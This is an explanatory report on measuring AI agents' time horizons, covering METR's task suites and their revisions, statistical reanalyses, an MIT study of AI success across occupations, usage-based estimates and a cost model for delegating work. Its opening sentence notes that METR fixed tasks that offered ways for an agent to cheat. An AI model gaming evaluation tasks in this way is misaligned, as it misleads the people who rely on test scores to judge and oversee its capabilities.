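As models improved, the original suite could barely distinguish strong models from very strong ones, because it had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more. In January, METR (2026) released a larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228 tasks, 31 of them that long. METR added 73 tasks, dropped 15 and changed 53, mostly to fix confusing instructions, scoring errors or ways for an agent to cheat. It then retested 14 models.

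| Model | 50% horizon, original suite | 50% horizon, Time Horizon 1.1 | 95% interval, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 min | 3.5 min | 1.6 to 6.9 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 60 min | 32 to 106 min |
| o3 | 94 min | 121 min | 74 to 201 min |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 18 min | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |

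Both columns cover the same models, so the differences between them come mostly from the tasks and from chance. Older models' time horizons fell and newer models' rose, which makes progress look faster. Measured from 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days on the original suite to 131 on the new one, and measured from 2024, it fell from 109 days to 89. The figure for the whole period since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but that trend still uses the original results for the three oldest models. Because the doubling time depends on the suite and the starting year, both should be reported with it.

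In March 2026, METR revised its figures again, correcting a mistake that had made the fitted curves too flat and inflated the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The estimate for Opus 4.6 fell from 14.5 hours to about 12. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the interval around that estimate as 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR added a notice to its results page saying that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks.

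METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models remained weaker at work that takes judgement than at coding.

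The same article gives the doubling time on METR's earlier graph as four months, close to the 131 days in Time Horizon 1.1. At that rate the horizon grows eightfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the older rate of seven months. As a rough check, the record rose from one hour in March 2025 to 12 hours, for Opus 4.6, in February 2026. That is about 3.6 doublings in 11 months, or about three months per doubling. But the 12-hour figure is very uncertain. The low end of its interval, 5.3 hours, would give about four and a half months per doubling, and the high end, 66 hours, would give less than two.

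In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest AI time horizon at the end of the year. When Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours a few weeks later, Cotra thought the forecast was much too low. Cotra did not take the 12 hours literally, because the task suite has few very long tasks and researchers had often guessed how long humans would take to do them.

Small differences in the doubling time change long-range forecasts a lot. METR counts a working month as 167 hours, which is 3.8 doublings from the 12-hour time horizon of Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The best models would reach a one-month horizon in the spring of 2027 if each doubling took four months, and in the spring of 2028 if each took seven. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues projected that models would reach it between mid-2028 and mid-2031, so progress has been faster than the trend they fitted.

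### Timing tasks that few people finish

A time horizon depends on how long tasks take people, which is hardest to measure for the long tasks that now matter most. Four attempts at a 30-hour task take 120 hours of skilled work, and some attempts will fail. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks in Time Horizon 1.1. For the others, a researcher estimated how long a person would need, sometimes with help from an expert.

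Barry compared estimated task times with measured times on tasks that had both. About 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the true length, so a task listed at 12 hours could easily take anywhere from 3 to 48 hours. Timing one person is not much better, since about 80% of individual attempts came within a factor of three. Averaging several attempts reduces this error.

If a suite contains many tasks and there are random errors in their estimated lengths, many of the tasks listed as longest will have overestimated lengths, so a model that passes them looks better than it is. Barry tried two corrections. Capping every task at eight hours lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by 10% to 15%. The other method adds extra noise to the data, measures how the horizons change and extrapolates back to data with no noise. It suggested lowering the strongest models' horizons by about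 30%, but Barry could not rule out any reduction between 0% and 60%.

Leaving out failed human attempts has the opposite effect, because it makes tasks look shorter and lowers the horizon of any model that passes them. Suppose four engineers try a task. Two finish, in 4 and 9 hours, and two give up after 12. METR would list the task at 6 hours, though half of the engineers needed more than 12. METR left out failures because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. That justifies ignoring some failures, but probably not all of them, since nearly half of all attempts at the longer tasks failed.

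*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on LessWrong in November, found that taking failed attempts into account raised horizons by 28% to 47%. Barry's noise correction lowers them by a similar amount, so METR's headline figures might be about right, but nobody has made both corrections together.

### Testing the statistics

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes people makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 AIs. They estimated each task's difficulty for AI with item-response theory, a method from exam design that works out how hard a question is from who gets it right. They then compared these estimates with the time people need.

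Difficulty for AI rose steadily with the time a task takes humans, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat. So a model that moves from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one has improved much less than a model that moves from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both have improved tenfold on METR's graph. Nguyen and Fithian's curve, which bends to follow the flat stretch, predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's straight-line version on all 12 of their measures.

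This mostly affects past estimates. The improvement came largely from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, such as GPT-4 and its contemporaries, and the different curves nearly coincide for the strongest models. Some of the growth measured from 2023 falls in the flat stretch, where longer tasks are only slightly harder for a model. The doublings since March 2025 all lie above that stretch, but nobody knows whether the line stays straight beyond 30 hours. If difficulty flattens out again between a day and a month, horizons could rise sharply without much change in what AI can do. If it steepens, horizons could stall while models keep improving.

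Nguyen and Fithian also found that an AI's results on repeated attempts at the same task agree far more than METR's model implies. If the attempts were independent, about 60% of the sets of attempts would have been all passes or all failures, but 83% were. This fits METR's own observation about GPT-5. Because of this agreement, researchers learn much less from eight attempts at one task than from one attempt at each of eight tasks.

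They did not dispute the exponential trend. When they plotted each AI's estimated ability directly, without converting it into human time, the rescaled result was almost identical to METR's published horizons. METR's graph may therefore be a good record of how quickly AI is improving at these software tasks, but a less reliable guide to how many minutes of human work a model from 2023 or 2024 could do.

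METR treats the time a person needs for each task as known exactly. ErnestScribbler reran the calculation, letting those times vary as much as the data on people suggest they might. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The time horizons were less stable. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

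An error that applies equally to every task shifts the trend line without changing its slope. If METR's engineers are all 2.3 times slower than the engineers a reader has in mind, horizons of 1, 2 and 4 hours should be 26, 52 and 104 minutes, each still double the one before. At four months per doubling, a factor of 2.3 moves any forecast date by only about five months.

An error that varies with task length would change the slope of the trend. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given its harder tasks to its stronger engineers, which can't be ruled out from the public data. If so, the long tasks would take an ordinary engineer longer than METR estimated, and the true trend is steeper than the published one. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check.

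The choice of tasks probably matters more than any of this. Changing the suite in January shortened the doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth, twice as much as ErnestScribbler's largest variation. Single tasks can also change the level a lot. About 15% of the tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 are public, and when Barry removed them, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of this drop of almost five hours came from the five public RE-Bench tasks. Opus 4.6 had done far better than the previous model on four of them. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks, and Opus 4.6 is generally strong at that kind of optimisation problem.

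### The critics and METR's reply

METR's graph is well known even among people who don't know how METR makes it. Nathan Witkin's essay *Against the METR graph*, published in Transformer, describes how engineers and businesspeople share it as evidence that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. Much of the criticism of the graph is about this use.

METR has defended the trend by pointing out that it found similar exponential growth in other fields, though at very different levels. Witkin, replying to a reader at Transformer, said the tests in those fields have the same faults: they often rely on guessed human times, their tasks are unrealistic in similar ways, and AI companies train their models heavily on all of them. Witkin is right that agreement between tests with shared faults is weak evidence. But the growth could still be real, because training on software tasks that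 a program can check does make models better at such tasks. The open question is how much of the gain carries over to work that can't be scored automatically.

*The “Length” of “Horizons”* argues that a sound measure of agency should describe how people differ, since people are the only good example of capable agents. Yet nobody would explain the achievements of Isaac Newton or James Watt by the length of their time horizons. This is a good argument against treating the horizon as a measure of agency in general. It is weaker against METR's definition, because the hours describe the difficulty of a task rather than a trait of the person or machine doing it.

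Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares horizons that OpenAI and Google have reported for real work inside the companies with horizons that a METR-style trend would predict for the same models. At an 80% success rate, the predictions were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. But METR did not measure the predicted horizons. Naam reconstructed them from a general index of AI ability, and an addendum discusses the objection that the index may not be the best measure. METR's own 80% figure for Opus 4.6 was only about an hour, so part of the gap comes from the extrapolation. A large part may still be real, because work inside a company is messier than a test and depends on knowledge that written instructions leave out.

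METR had accepted many of these points before most of the criticism appeared. In a list of the method's limitations published in January (METR, 2026), Thomas Kwa, the first author of the original paper, wrote that many people overstate how precise the numbers are and draw conclusions that the evidence doesn't fully support. Kwa would not say whether the true horizon of Opus 4.5 was 3.5 hours or 6.5, and saw little point in caring whether one model was 10% or 20% ahead of another. Horizons also vary by field. They are similar in maths and software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks where an AI has to operate a computer by looking at the screen.

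Some of the limitations Kwa lists are more serious than any the method's critics had raised. METR mostly writes tasks that current models can't do but might manage within a year or two, which could bias the suite towards skills AI is about to gain. AI companies can also train models on any task that a program can grade, so an automatically graded test must be more realistic than the companies' own training tasks to avoid overstating what models can do, and such tests are hard to make. On SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance software jobs with real prices, OpenAI found no relation between a job's price and whether a model could do it. Price should roughly reflect the hours a job takes, so this suggests that length may not predict success on ordinary paid software work in the way METR's curve requires. Kwa does not know why OpenAI got this result.

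Kwa also warned against reading the horizon as a measure of automation. Some work is worth handing over only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. METR can't estimate a 99% horizon, because it would need about 300 very different tasks at each length and almost no scoring errors. Doubling the horizon also doesn't double the work that AI takes over, because an agent that needs half as many human interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each intervention will then take longer.

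Kwa still defended the long-run growth rate, one doubling every six or seven months, and the resulting forecast of a one-month horizon in 2030. The reanalyses partly support this, since errors in the level of the horizons barely affect the growth rate and none of the reanalyses has found that the growth isn't exponential. But the rate has increased. Measured with Time Horizon 1.1, the doubling time since 2023 is a little over four months, and if that pace holds, a one-month horizon will arrive more than two years earlier than forecast.

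It is less clear what a very long horizon means than when an AI will reach one. When Kwa wrote, every task in METR's suite was self-contained, whereas most projects that take people months involve other people. Kwa asked whether an AI with a three-year horizon could do a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or could do the whole job alone. Kwa concluded that the question had no right answer, because METR had no tasks in which an agent works back and forth with a person.

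## Task length and AI success in ordinary occupations

Longer tasks are harder for AI in METR's software suite, but most jobs involve little or no software work. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), covers other kinds of work. It takes its tasks from O*NET, as exposure scores do, and plots AI success against the time a person would need, as METR does. AI did only slightly worse on long tasks than on short ones.

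### From O*NET tasks to worker ratings

The researchers started with 18,786 O*NET tasks and used GPT-4 to pick out those on which an LLM might save at least 10% of the time. That left 11,768 tasks (63%). Eloundou and colleagues had required a 50% saving, so this list is broader and includes many tasks that are only partly writing. GPT-5 then wrote examples of each task, all about 150 words long and containing all the information needed for an answer. In the example for preparing restaurant bills, the till has failed and a table of five needs three handwritten bills, with half-price appetizers, one free dish and different taxes on food and alcohol.

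Each example went to five of 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025. The models had to answer in 700 words or fewer. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated the answers without knowing that AI had written them. They scored each answer from 1 to 9, according to how a manager would see it. An answer that scores 7 is just good enough to use without edits, an 8 matches an average worker's, and a 9 is better than an average worker's. Answers that score below 7 need editing or a fresh start. On the restaurant bills, one model charged two groups $6 each for half a plate of calamari when each owed $3, and the rater noted factual errors. Raters also estimated how long each example would take a person.

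The July 2026 version of the study covers 6,648 tasks, 12,078 examples and 60,845 ratings. The researchers discarded and replaced about 43% of the data they first collected because raters were careless, contradicted themselves or gave implausible times. The AI answers were usable without edits 60% of the time, at least as good as an average worker's 49.7% of the time, and better 27% of the time. The median example would take a person 2.75 hours, and a tenth of the examples would take 25 hours or more.

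### A flat curve and a steep one

Across all the models, the fitted curve is

log-odds of success = 1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀(minutes a person needs)

When a task takes ten times as long, the log-odds of success fall by 0.27. Mertens and colleagues also refitted METR's 2025 data and got a fall of 1.08, four times as steep. For a task of two and a half hours, the MIT formula gives a success rate of about 61%. The table shows the success rates for shorter and longer tasks if every curve passes through that point.

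| Curve | Fall in log-odds when task time doubles | Fall when it grows tenfold | Success at 15 minutes | Success at 2.5 hours | Success at 25 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mertens and colleagues, all models together | 0.08 | 0.27 | 67% | 61% | 54% |
| METR's data, MIT refit | 0.33 | 1.08 | 82% | 61% | 34% |
| METR's data, average for a single model | 0.6 | 2.0 | 92% | 61% | 17% |

The last two rows come from the same tasks. The MIT refit is probably flatter because it fits one curve to all of METR's models. Suppose one model has a 50% horizon of 6 minutes and another has a 50% horizon of 10 hours, and each loses 2.0 in log-odds per tenfold increase in task length. Their average success is 74% at 6 minutes and 26% at 10 hours. A single curve through those averages falls by only about 1.05 in log-odds per tenfold increase, about half as steep as either model's own curve.

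Mertens and colleagues also fitted each model separately and, with few exceptions, got curves no steeper than the pooled one, so pooling doesn't explain why the MIT curve is flat. Comparing individual models therefore widens the gap from a factor of four to about seven.

The paper's title refers to two ways AI could spread through the economy. If the curve of success rate against task length is steep, AI nearly always fails at tasks of a certain length and, a model or two later, nearly always succeeds, so automation arrives like a crashing wave for people who do work of that length. If the curve is flat, AI improves gradually at tasks of every length, like a rising tide. In the paper's data, newer models improved on older ones by about the same amount at every length, while larger models were clearly better than smaller ones at short tasks but only a little better at long ones.

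### Doubling times on a flat curve

Mertens and colleagues report that the length of task that AI can do at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months between spring 2024 and summer 2025. This is faster than METR's figure of about four months, but it doesn't mean that AI improved faster at office work than at software. The doubling time depends on the slope:

doubling time in months = fall in log-odds per tenfold increase × 0.301 ÷ monthly gain in log-odds

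For the best models of each period, the log-odds of success fell by 0.308 for each tenfold increase in task length (the slope) and rose by 0.411 a year, or 0.034 a month. Dividing 0.308 by 0.034 and multiplying by 0.301 (log₁₀ 2, which converts a tenfold increase into a doubling) gives a doubling time of 2.7 months for the length of task that AI can complete at a given success rate. With the same yearly gain, the doubling time would be 9.5 months if the slope were 1.08, and 17.5 months with METR's single-model slope. In all three cases, AI's success rate on a task it completes half the time would rise to 60% after a year.

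METR's own trend shows AI's success rate on a given task improving about four times as fast as it did for the MIT models, even though the MIT models had shorter doubling times. In METR's trend, the log-odds of success rise by 0.6 with each doubling of the time horizon, which takes a little over four months. That is a rise of about 1.7 a year, which would take the success rate on a task from 50% to 84%.

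The MIT results for stricter standards show the same problem. The doubling time is 2.7 months for answers that are just usable and 1.6 months for answers better than an average worker's, so progress looks faster at the higher standard. Yet the failure rate takes 2.2 to 2.8 years to halve at the lower standard and 3.2 to 4.5 years at the higher one. The doubling time is shorter at the higher standard because the curve is flatter. Halving the failure rate takes longer because failures are initially much more common.

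Such a flat curve also makes horizons very sensitive to the chosen success rate. According to the formula for the best models, the 80% horizon in August 2025 was a few minutes, while the 50% horizon was more than 1,000 hours, far longer than nearly any task in the survey. Neither number would help an employer decide which tasks to give to AI. Mertens and colleagues prefer to report changes in the success rate. On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

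The short doubling time does indicate how closely together short and long tasks reach a given standard. If the MIT trend continued, AI would reach 95% success on 15-minute tasks around the end of 2029 and on 25-hour tasks around the middle of 2031. An employer who waits for 95% success before handing work to AI could see most text work reach that standard within a year and a half, after years in which almost none did. Mertens and colleagues argue that a rising tide gives workers and governments time to adapt. People would indeed see it coming, but workers would have few kinds of text work left to move into, as the researchers acknowledge.

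They forecast that AI will produce usable answers to most of these tasks 88% to 97% of the time by 2030. They call this an upper bound because growth in computing power may slow. The forecast could still be too low, since the newest model in the study is from August 2025 and METR's time horizons have since grown faster than their 2025 trend.

### Differences between kinds of work

The MIT study also fitted separate curves for 22 groups of occupations. Eight of them show the range.

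| Occupation group | Usable without edits | Average task time (hours) | Change in log-odds per tenfold increase | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal care and service | 65.5% | 2.9 | −0.39 | 0.11 |
| Architecture and engineering | 55.1% | 21.3 | −0.34 | 0.08 |
| Computer and mathematical | 55.6% | 20.2 | −0.29 | 0.06 |
| Management | 56.0% | 16.8 | −0.28 | 0.06 |
| Office and administrative support | 63.9% | 3.2 | −0.14 | 0.07 |
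| Healthcare practitioners and technical | 64.9% | 3.8 | −0.06 | 0.07 |
| Construction and extraction | 68.4% | 12.1 | −0.04 | 0.18 |
| Legal | 49.8% | 10.1 | +0.07 | 0.20 |

In 11 of the 22 groups, success fell detectably with task length, by 0.14 to 0.39 per tenfold increase. In the other 11, the slope could not be distinguished from zero. Some of those groups have few ratings. The legal estimate rests on 600 and is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.3 to a rise of almost 0.5. The healthcare estimate rests on 5,235 ratings and rules out a fall of much more than 0.2, so success there depends very little on length. Customer service representatives belong to the office and administrative group, where a tenfold increase in length lowers success by only about three and a half percentage points.

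Part of the pooled slope comes from differences between occupations. When the researchers compared tasks only within the same occupation and allowed for the raters' backgrounds, the fall shrank to 0.17.

AI has a higher success rate in construction than in computer work, although construction's exposure score is only about a tenth as high. The MIT success rate covers only the tasks that GPT-4 selected, which exclude physical building work, so the 68% rate in construction means that AI is good at the trade's paperwork.

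In the MIT study, the fall in AI success with task length is 0.29 for computer work, close to the average across occupations. If software were unusual, computer work should have a much steeper slope than other occupations, as METR's tasks do. The way the MIT study tests AI may therefore matter more than the kind of job.

### Benchmarks where length says little

METR had already found places where its method fails. In July 2025, it applied the method to nine existing benchmarks, or sets of test problems, using published scores and estimates of how long the problems take people. On maths contests, science questions and programming, the best models had horizons of about one to three hours or more, and horizons doubled every two to six months. The horizon of Tesla's self-driving software doubled only about every 20 months.

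Questions about videos did not fit METR's time-horizon method. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82% of questions about clips shorter than two minutes and 67% of questions about videos lasting 30 minutes to an hour. If that decline continued, its success rate would fall below 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes, but METR did not credit the model with a time horizon of about 17 hours. A person can skip through a video, and a question about a long video may take no more steps to answer than one about a short video. Even the length of the relevant passages had little or no effect on the success of a smaller OpenAI model that METR tested.

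METR leaves a benchmark out of its main analysis if more than half of the models tested on it lose less than 0.25 in log-odds of success for each doubling of task length, because task length is then too weak a predictor of difficulty. In the pooled MIT data, the loss is 0.08 per doubling, and it reaches only 0.12 in personal care, the occupation group with the steepest slope. METR applies its limit to individual models, but most of the MIT curves for individual models are no steeper than the pooled curve, so the MIT data would almost certainly fail METR's test.

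The relationship between task length and AI success can also weaken as models improve. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4 Turbo did clearly worse on questions that take people longer. The much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did not, because it got most of the questions right. For such cases, METR suggests reporting a plain percentage score, or how quickly AI finishes the work and how much more people produce with it.

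METR also pointed out that its benchmarks mostly leave out the key skills of management and nursing, the two most common well-paid occupations in the United States. The MIT survey includes management tasks and a large group of healthcare tasks, but only the parts that can be done in writing. The slopes for management and healthcare, 0.08 and 0.02 per doubling of task length, are too flat to estimate a time horizon.

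### Counting steps instead of hours

Mertens and colleagues offer an explanation for why slopes differ. Suppose a task contains a number of critical steps, each depending on the ones before, and a serious mistake at any step ruins the result. AI succeeds if it gets through all of them before its first such mistake. The number of critical steps grows with the time a person needs, raised to a power γ:

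critical steps = constant × (human time)^γ

The number of steps a model completes also varies between attempts. If σ measures that variation on a logarithmic scale, the log-odds of success fall by γ ÷ σ for each tenfold increase in task time. A curve is therefore steep when longer tasks contain many more dependent steps, and flat when they contain only a few more.

Suppose σ is the same in both sets of data and γ is 1 for METR's tasks, so a task ten times as long has ten times as many critical steps. For the MIT survey's slope to be a quarter as steep, its γ would have to be one quarter. A task ten times as long would then have only 1.8 times as many critical steps. Software projects may be like the first case, because each piece of code has to work with the pieces before it. Long reports may be closer to the second, if a weak paragraph does little harm to later pages.

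In mathematics, AI success depends strongly on task length. Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, studied 3,840 AI attempts at 50 problems from a website where people use mathematics and programming to find a single number. They tested a rule in which AI has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every unit of work, so its success rate falls by a constant factor with each extra hour a task takes a human. If AI completes 61% of two-and-a-half-hour tasks, this rule gives 95% at 15 minutes and less than 1% at 25 hours, where the MIT curve gives 54%.

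The rule fitted the maths problems moderately well. For the typical model, it explained about 92% of the variation between groups of problems, though grouping makes almost any fit look better. Holmes and Schmitt do not take the rule literally, because many of these problems depend on one good idea rather than a long, error-free derivation.

The step model alone can't show why the MIT curve is flat. The slope gives only the ratio of γ to σ, so unpredictable results flatten a curve just as independent steps do. Some of that unpredictability may come from the people or programs that grade the work.

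*BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) found a similar contrast among benchmarks. Success fell much more steeply with estimated human time on METR's tasks and on a set of real software bugs than on GDPval, a collection of tasks that professionals wrote for 44 occupations. It also fell gently on machine-learning competitions, which are technical work. But Liu and colleagues inferred the human times on GDPval from which models succeeded, so their GDPval curve shows how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones and gives no independent evidence about task length. They also had an AI model judge the GDPval work, and an inconsistent judge would flatten the curve.

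### How the survey could flatten the curve

Mertens and colleagues tested two other explanations for the gap between their slope and METR's. One was that METR's data include tasks of a few seconds, which AI nearly always gets right, while O*NET has no tasks that simple. Removing METR's shortest tasks changed its slope only slightly, from 1.08 to 0.99.

The second explanation is that raters misjudged the times. They estimated how long each example would take, usually after seeing the AI's answers, and nobody timed a person doing it. Random errors in such estimates flatten a curve. The researchers added artificial errors to a simulated steep curve and found that the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to bring 1.08 down to 0.27, which they consider implausible. METR's own guesses at the length of software tasks were typically much closer. Survey takers guessing at an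 imaginary task may do worse, but they are unlikely to be far enough off to explain the whole gap.

Inconsistent ratings could have a similar effect. If raters scored some answers more or less at random, the slope near the middle of the curve would shrink by roughly the share of random scores. About three quarters of the scores would have to be random to reduce the slope from 1.08 to 0.27. A smaller share might still explain some of the difference, but the share can't be estimated from the survey because nearly every example had only one rater.

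The examples raise a more serious doubt about whether the tasks test the work itself. In one, which a rater estimated at a week of work, the AI has at most 700 words to describe a nine-month programme for training future managers and how to evaluate it. The programme is for a manufacturer with two sites, three shifts, a union and a budget of $150,000. A training specialist would presumably spend much of that week talking to managers, finding mentors and adjusting the plan, none of which the answer requires. In another example, based on the O*NET task of helping students outside class, the AI outlines how it would run a 30-minute video call with a student but doesn't hold the call.

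The researchers told the models to keep answers to 700 words so that raters would not have too much to read. They argue that this should, if anything, have hurt AI on long tasks and made the slope steeper, and they note that 84% of answers were shorter than 600 words. But the limit may also have helped AI on long tasks and made the slope flatter. It makes all answers about the same length, so AI has a similar number of chances to go wrong whether the task is an hour of work or a week. Raters also can't see whether a plan would work by reading it, whereas METR's programs run the code.

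GPT-5 wrote each example to contain all the information that the answer required. The models did not have to find a file, ask a colleague, learn that the brief was wrong or use any software. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that these limits exclude some kinds of work, and present the results as a measure of capability, not adoption. The 60% is probably best read as how often AI writes an acceptable first answer once someone has collected the facts. Writing that answer is most of the work in some call centre tasks, such as replying to a written complaint, but it may be a small part of a project manager's job.

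### Success by task length in real use

*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of invented examples by using records of real conversations. It covers a million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, and a million exchanges through the company's programming interface (API), which businesses use to build Claude into their own software. The data come from November 2025, when most users had Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude estimated how long each piece of work would take a person and whether the work had succeeded, and the researchers averaged the results for each O*NET task.

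On the API, success fell from about 60% on tasks shorter than an hour to about 45% on tasks of five hours or more, and the fitted line crossed 50% at 3.5 hours. METR's 50% horizon for the same model was about two hours. If the short tasks average half an hour and the long ones eight hours, the log-odds of success on the API fell by about 0.15 per doubling of task length, a steeper decline than in the MIT survey but a shallower one than in METR's tests. On Claude.ai, success fell more slowly, and the fitted line reaches 50% only when extrapolated to about 19 hours.

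One reason for the difference is that API exchanges in the data consist of a single request and answer, while a person chatting can spot mistakes and ask for corrections, which breaks a long task into shorter ones that are each checked. The 19-hour figure therefore applies to Claude working with its user. The way people work with Claude is also changing. In its June report, Anthropic (2026) found that a typical chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds, while a typical session in Claude Code, its coding agent, produced one from a single prompt. Anthropic added that chat records no longer fully capture how people use AI.

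Users also choose what to delegate. In its summary of the November data, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that people bring Claude the tasks they are more confident will work. If an office has ten long tasks, of which Claude could do three, and the staff try only the five most promising, including those three, the recorded success rate is 60%, but the rate for all ten would be 30%. Long tasks take more effort to set up, so people may be choosier about them, which would flatten the curve of success against task length.

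This kind of selection can also hide progress. Appel and colleagues warn that a better model might not raise success rates, because users would give it harder versions of the same tasks. METR avoids the problem by giving every model the same set of tasks, and the MIT researchers reduce it by assigning the examples themselves. Usage records cover work that people wanted done, but omit tasks that nobody thought worth asking a model to do.

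## Success rates, checking and recovery from errors

Whether a task is worth handing to an AI depends on how often the AI succeeds, what it costs the employer to find the failures, and what the missed failures cost. The firm in the refund example checked nothing and paid $100 for every mistake. Most firms can instead have a person check the AI's work, which helps if checking is much quicker than doing the work and catches most of the errors.

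### When handing work over pays

Five quantities matter:

- T, the hours a person needs to do the task
- c, the checking cost, meaning the hours a person needs to find out whether the AI's output is acceptable
- p, the AI's success rate
- q, the share of the AI's failures that checking catches
- D, the damage from a missed failure, converted into hours of work

Handing the task over pays when

c + (1 − p) × [qT + (1 − q)D] < T

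The employer pays the checking cost every time. The AI fails with probability 1 − p. If the checker notices, a person does the task from scratch, which takes T hours. If the checker doesn't notice, the damage costs D hours. The right-hand side is the cost of having a person do the task without AI. (The price of running the AI can go into c.) Solving for the success rate gives

p > 1 − (T − c) ÷ [qT + (1 − q)D]

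Suppose a task takes a person four hours, checking the AI's work takes half an hour, and the checker catches 80% of failures. If the task is an internal sales summary, a missed error might take 40 hours to fix. Each AI failure then adds an average of 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 40 = 11.2 hours of work, so using the AI saves time only if it succeeds in more than 69% of attempts. If the task is a supplier contract, a missed error might take 400 hours to fix. The average then rises to 83.2 hours, and the AI has to succeed in about 96% of attempts.

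Better checking can lower these thresholds a lot. The table keeps the four-hour task and varies the check.

| Check | Success rate needed if D = 40 hours | Success rate needed if D = 400 hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 99% |
| Half an hour, catches 80% of failures | 69% | 96% |
| One hour, catches 95% of failures | 48% | 87% |
| Half an hour, catches every failure | 13% | 13% |

In the last row, the damage no longer matters, and handing over the task is worthwhile once p exceeds c ÷ T. Work that a computer can verify, such as a formal mathematical proof, comes close to this case, so an AI that fails most of the time can still be worth using for it.

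The same ratio explains why people still do many short tasks that are well within AI's time horizon. Ho (2025), in *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, asked why AI had not taken over email when the best agents had a one-hour horizon and most emails take less than an hour to write. Ho went through a year of received messages and found that the AI would usually have lacked some fact or knowledge of the recipient's preferences. Supplying these takes time, which counts toward c. If an email takes ten minutes to write, four minutes to explain to an AI and three minutes to read over, using the AI saves time on average only if it gets the email right more than 70% of the time, even if the sender spots every bad draft.

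The rule also assumes that people make no mistakes. If a person drafting the contract would make a 400-hour mistake once in a hundred attempts, the task takes 8 hours on average without AI instead of 4, and the AI's required success rate falls from 96% to 91%. But data on human error are hard to interpret. Ho points out that many people who failed METR's tasks lacked the expertise or gave up, partly because the pay rewarded moving on quickly.

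Neither an exposure score nor a time horizon includes c, q or D. A rater who judges whether an LLM would halve the time on a task may allow for checking, but the label doesn't record how much. A time horizon supplies only p, so given the same horizon, one employer may hand over a four-hour task while another keeps it. With METR's average success-duration slope of 0.6 per doubling, the sales summary becomes worth handing over when the best agent's 50% horizon reaches about 10 hours, and the contract when it reaches about 148 hours. If the horizon doubles every four months, the contract reaches that point about 16 months after the sales summary.

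### Failure at a constant rate

The 148-hour figure depends on the top end of METR's fitted curve, where data are scarce, and other curves fit the results about as well. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest one, the rule that Holmes and Schmitt later tested on maths problems. An agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work that a task contains, as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in every minute. Success then falls exponentially with length, and the 50% horizon h is the agent's half-life:

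p = 0.5^(task length ÷ h)

If an agent fails at a constant rate as it works, doubling the length of a task squares its success rate. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. An agent with a half-life of eight hours succeeds on 92% of one-hour tasks, 71% of four-hour tasks, 25% of 16-hour tasks and 3% of 40-hour tasks. METR's curve with the same 50% horizon gives 86%, 65%, 35% and 20% for those lengths.

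Ord's suggested cause is that an agent that rarely recovers from a mistake fails the whole task at its first serious error, which is close to the step model of Mertens and colleagues. The people in METR's study did better than the half-life model predicts. About half succeeded on tasks of an hour and a half, which under the model implies 6% at 12 hours, but more than 20% succeeded at that length. People may have been better at repairing earlier mistakes. Ord noted another possible explanation, that the group mixed strong and weak workers.

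In a simple model, an agent that has a 10% chance of spoiling its work each hour and never repairs it has a 66% chance of success after four hours and a 1.5% chance after 40. If it also has a 30% chance each hour of noticing and fixing spoiled work, its chance of success is 78% after four hours and still 75% after 40. The chance of success levels off because the agent fixes old mistakes about as often as it makes new ones.

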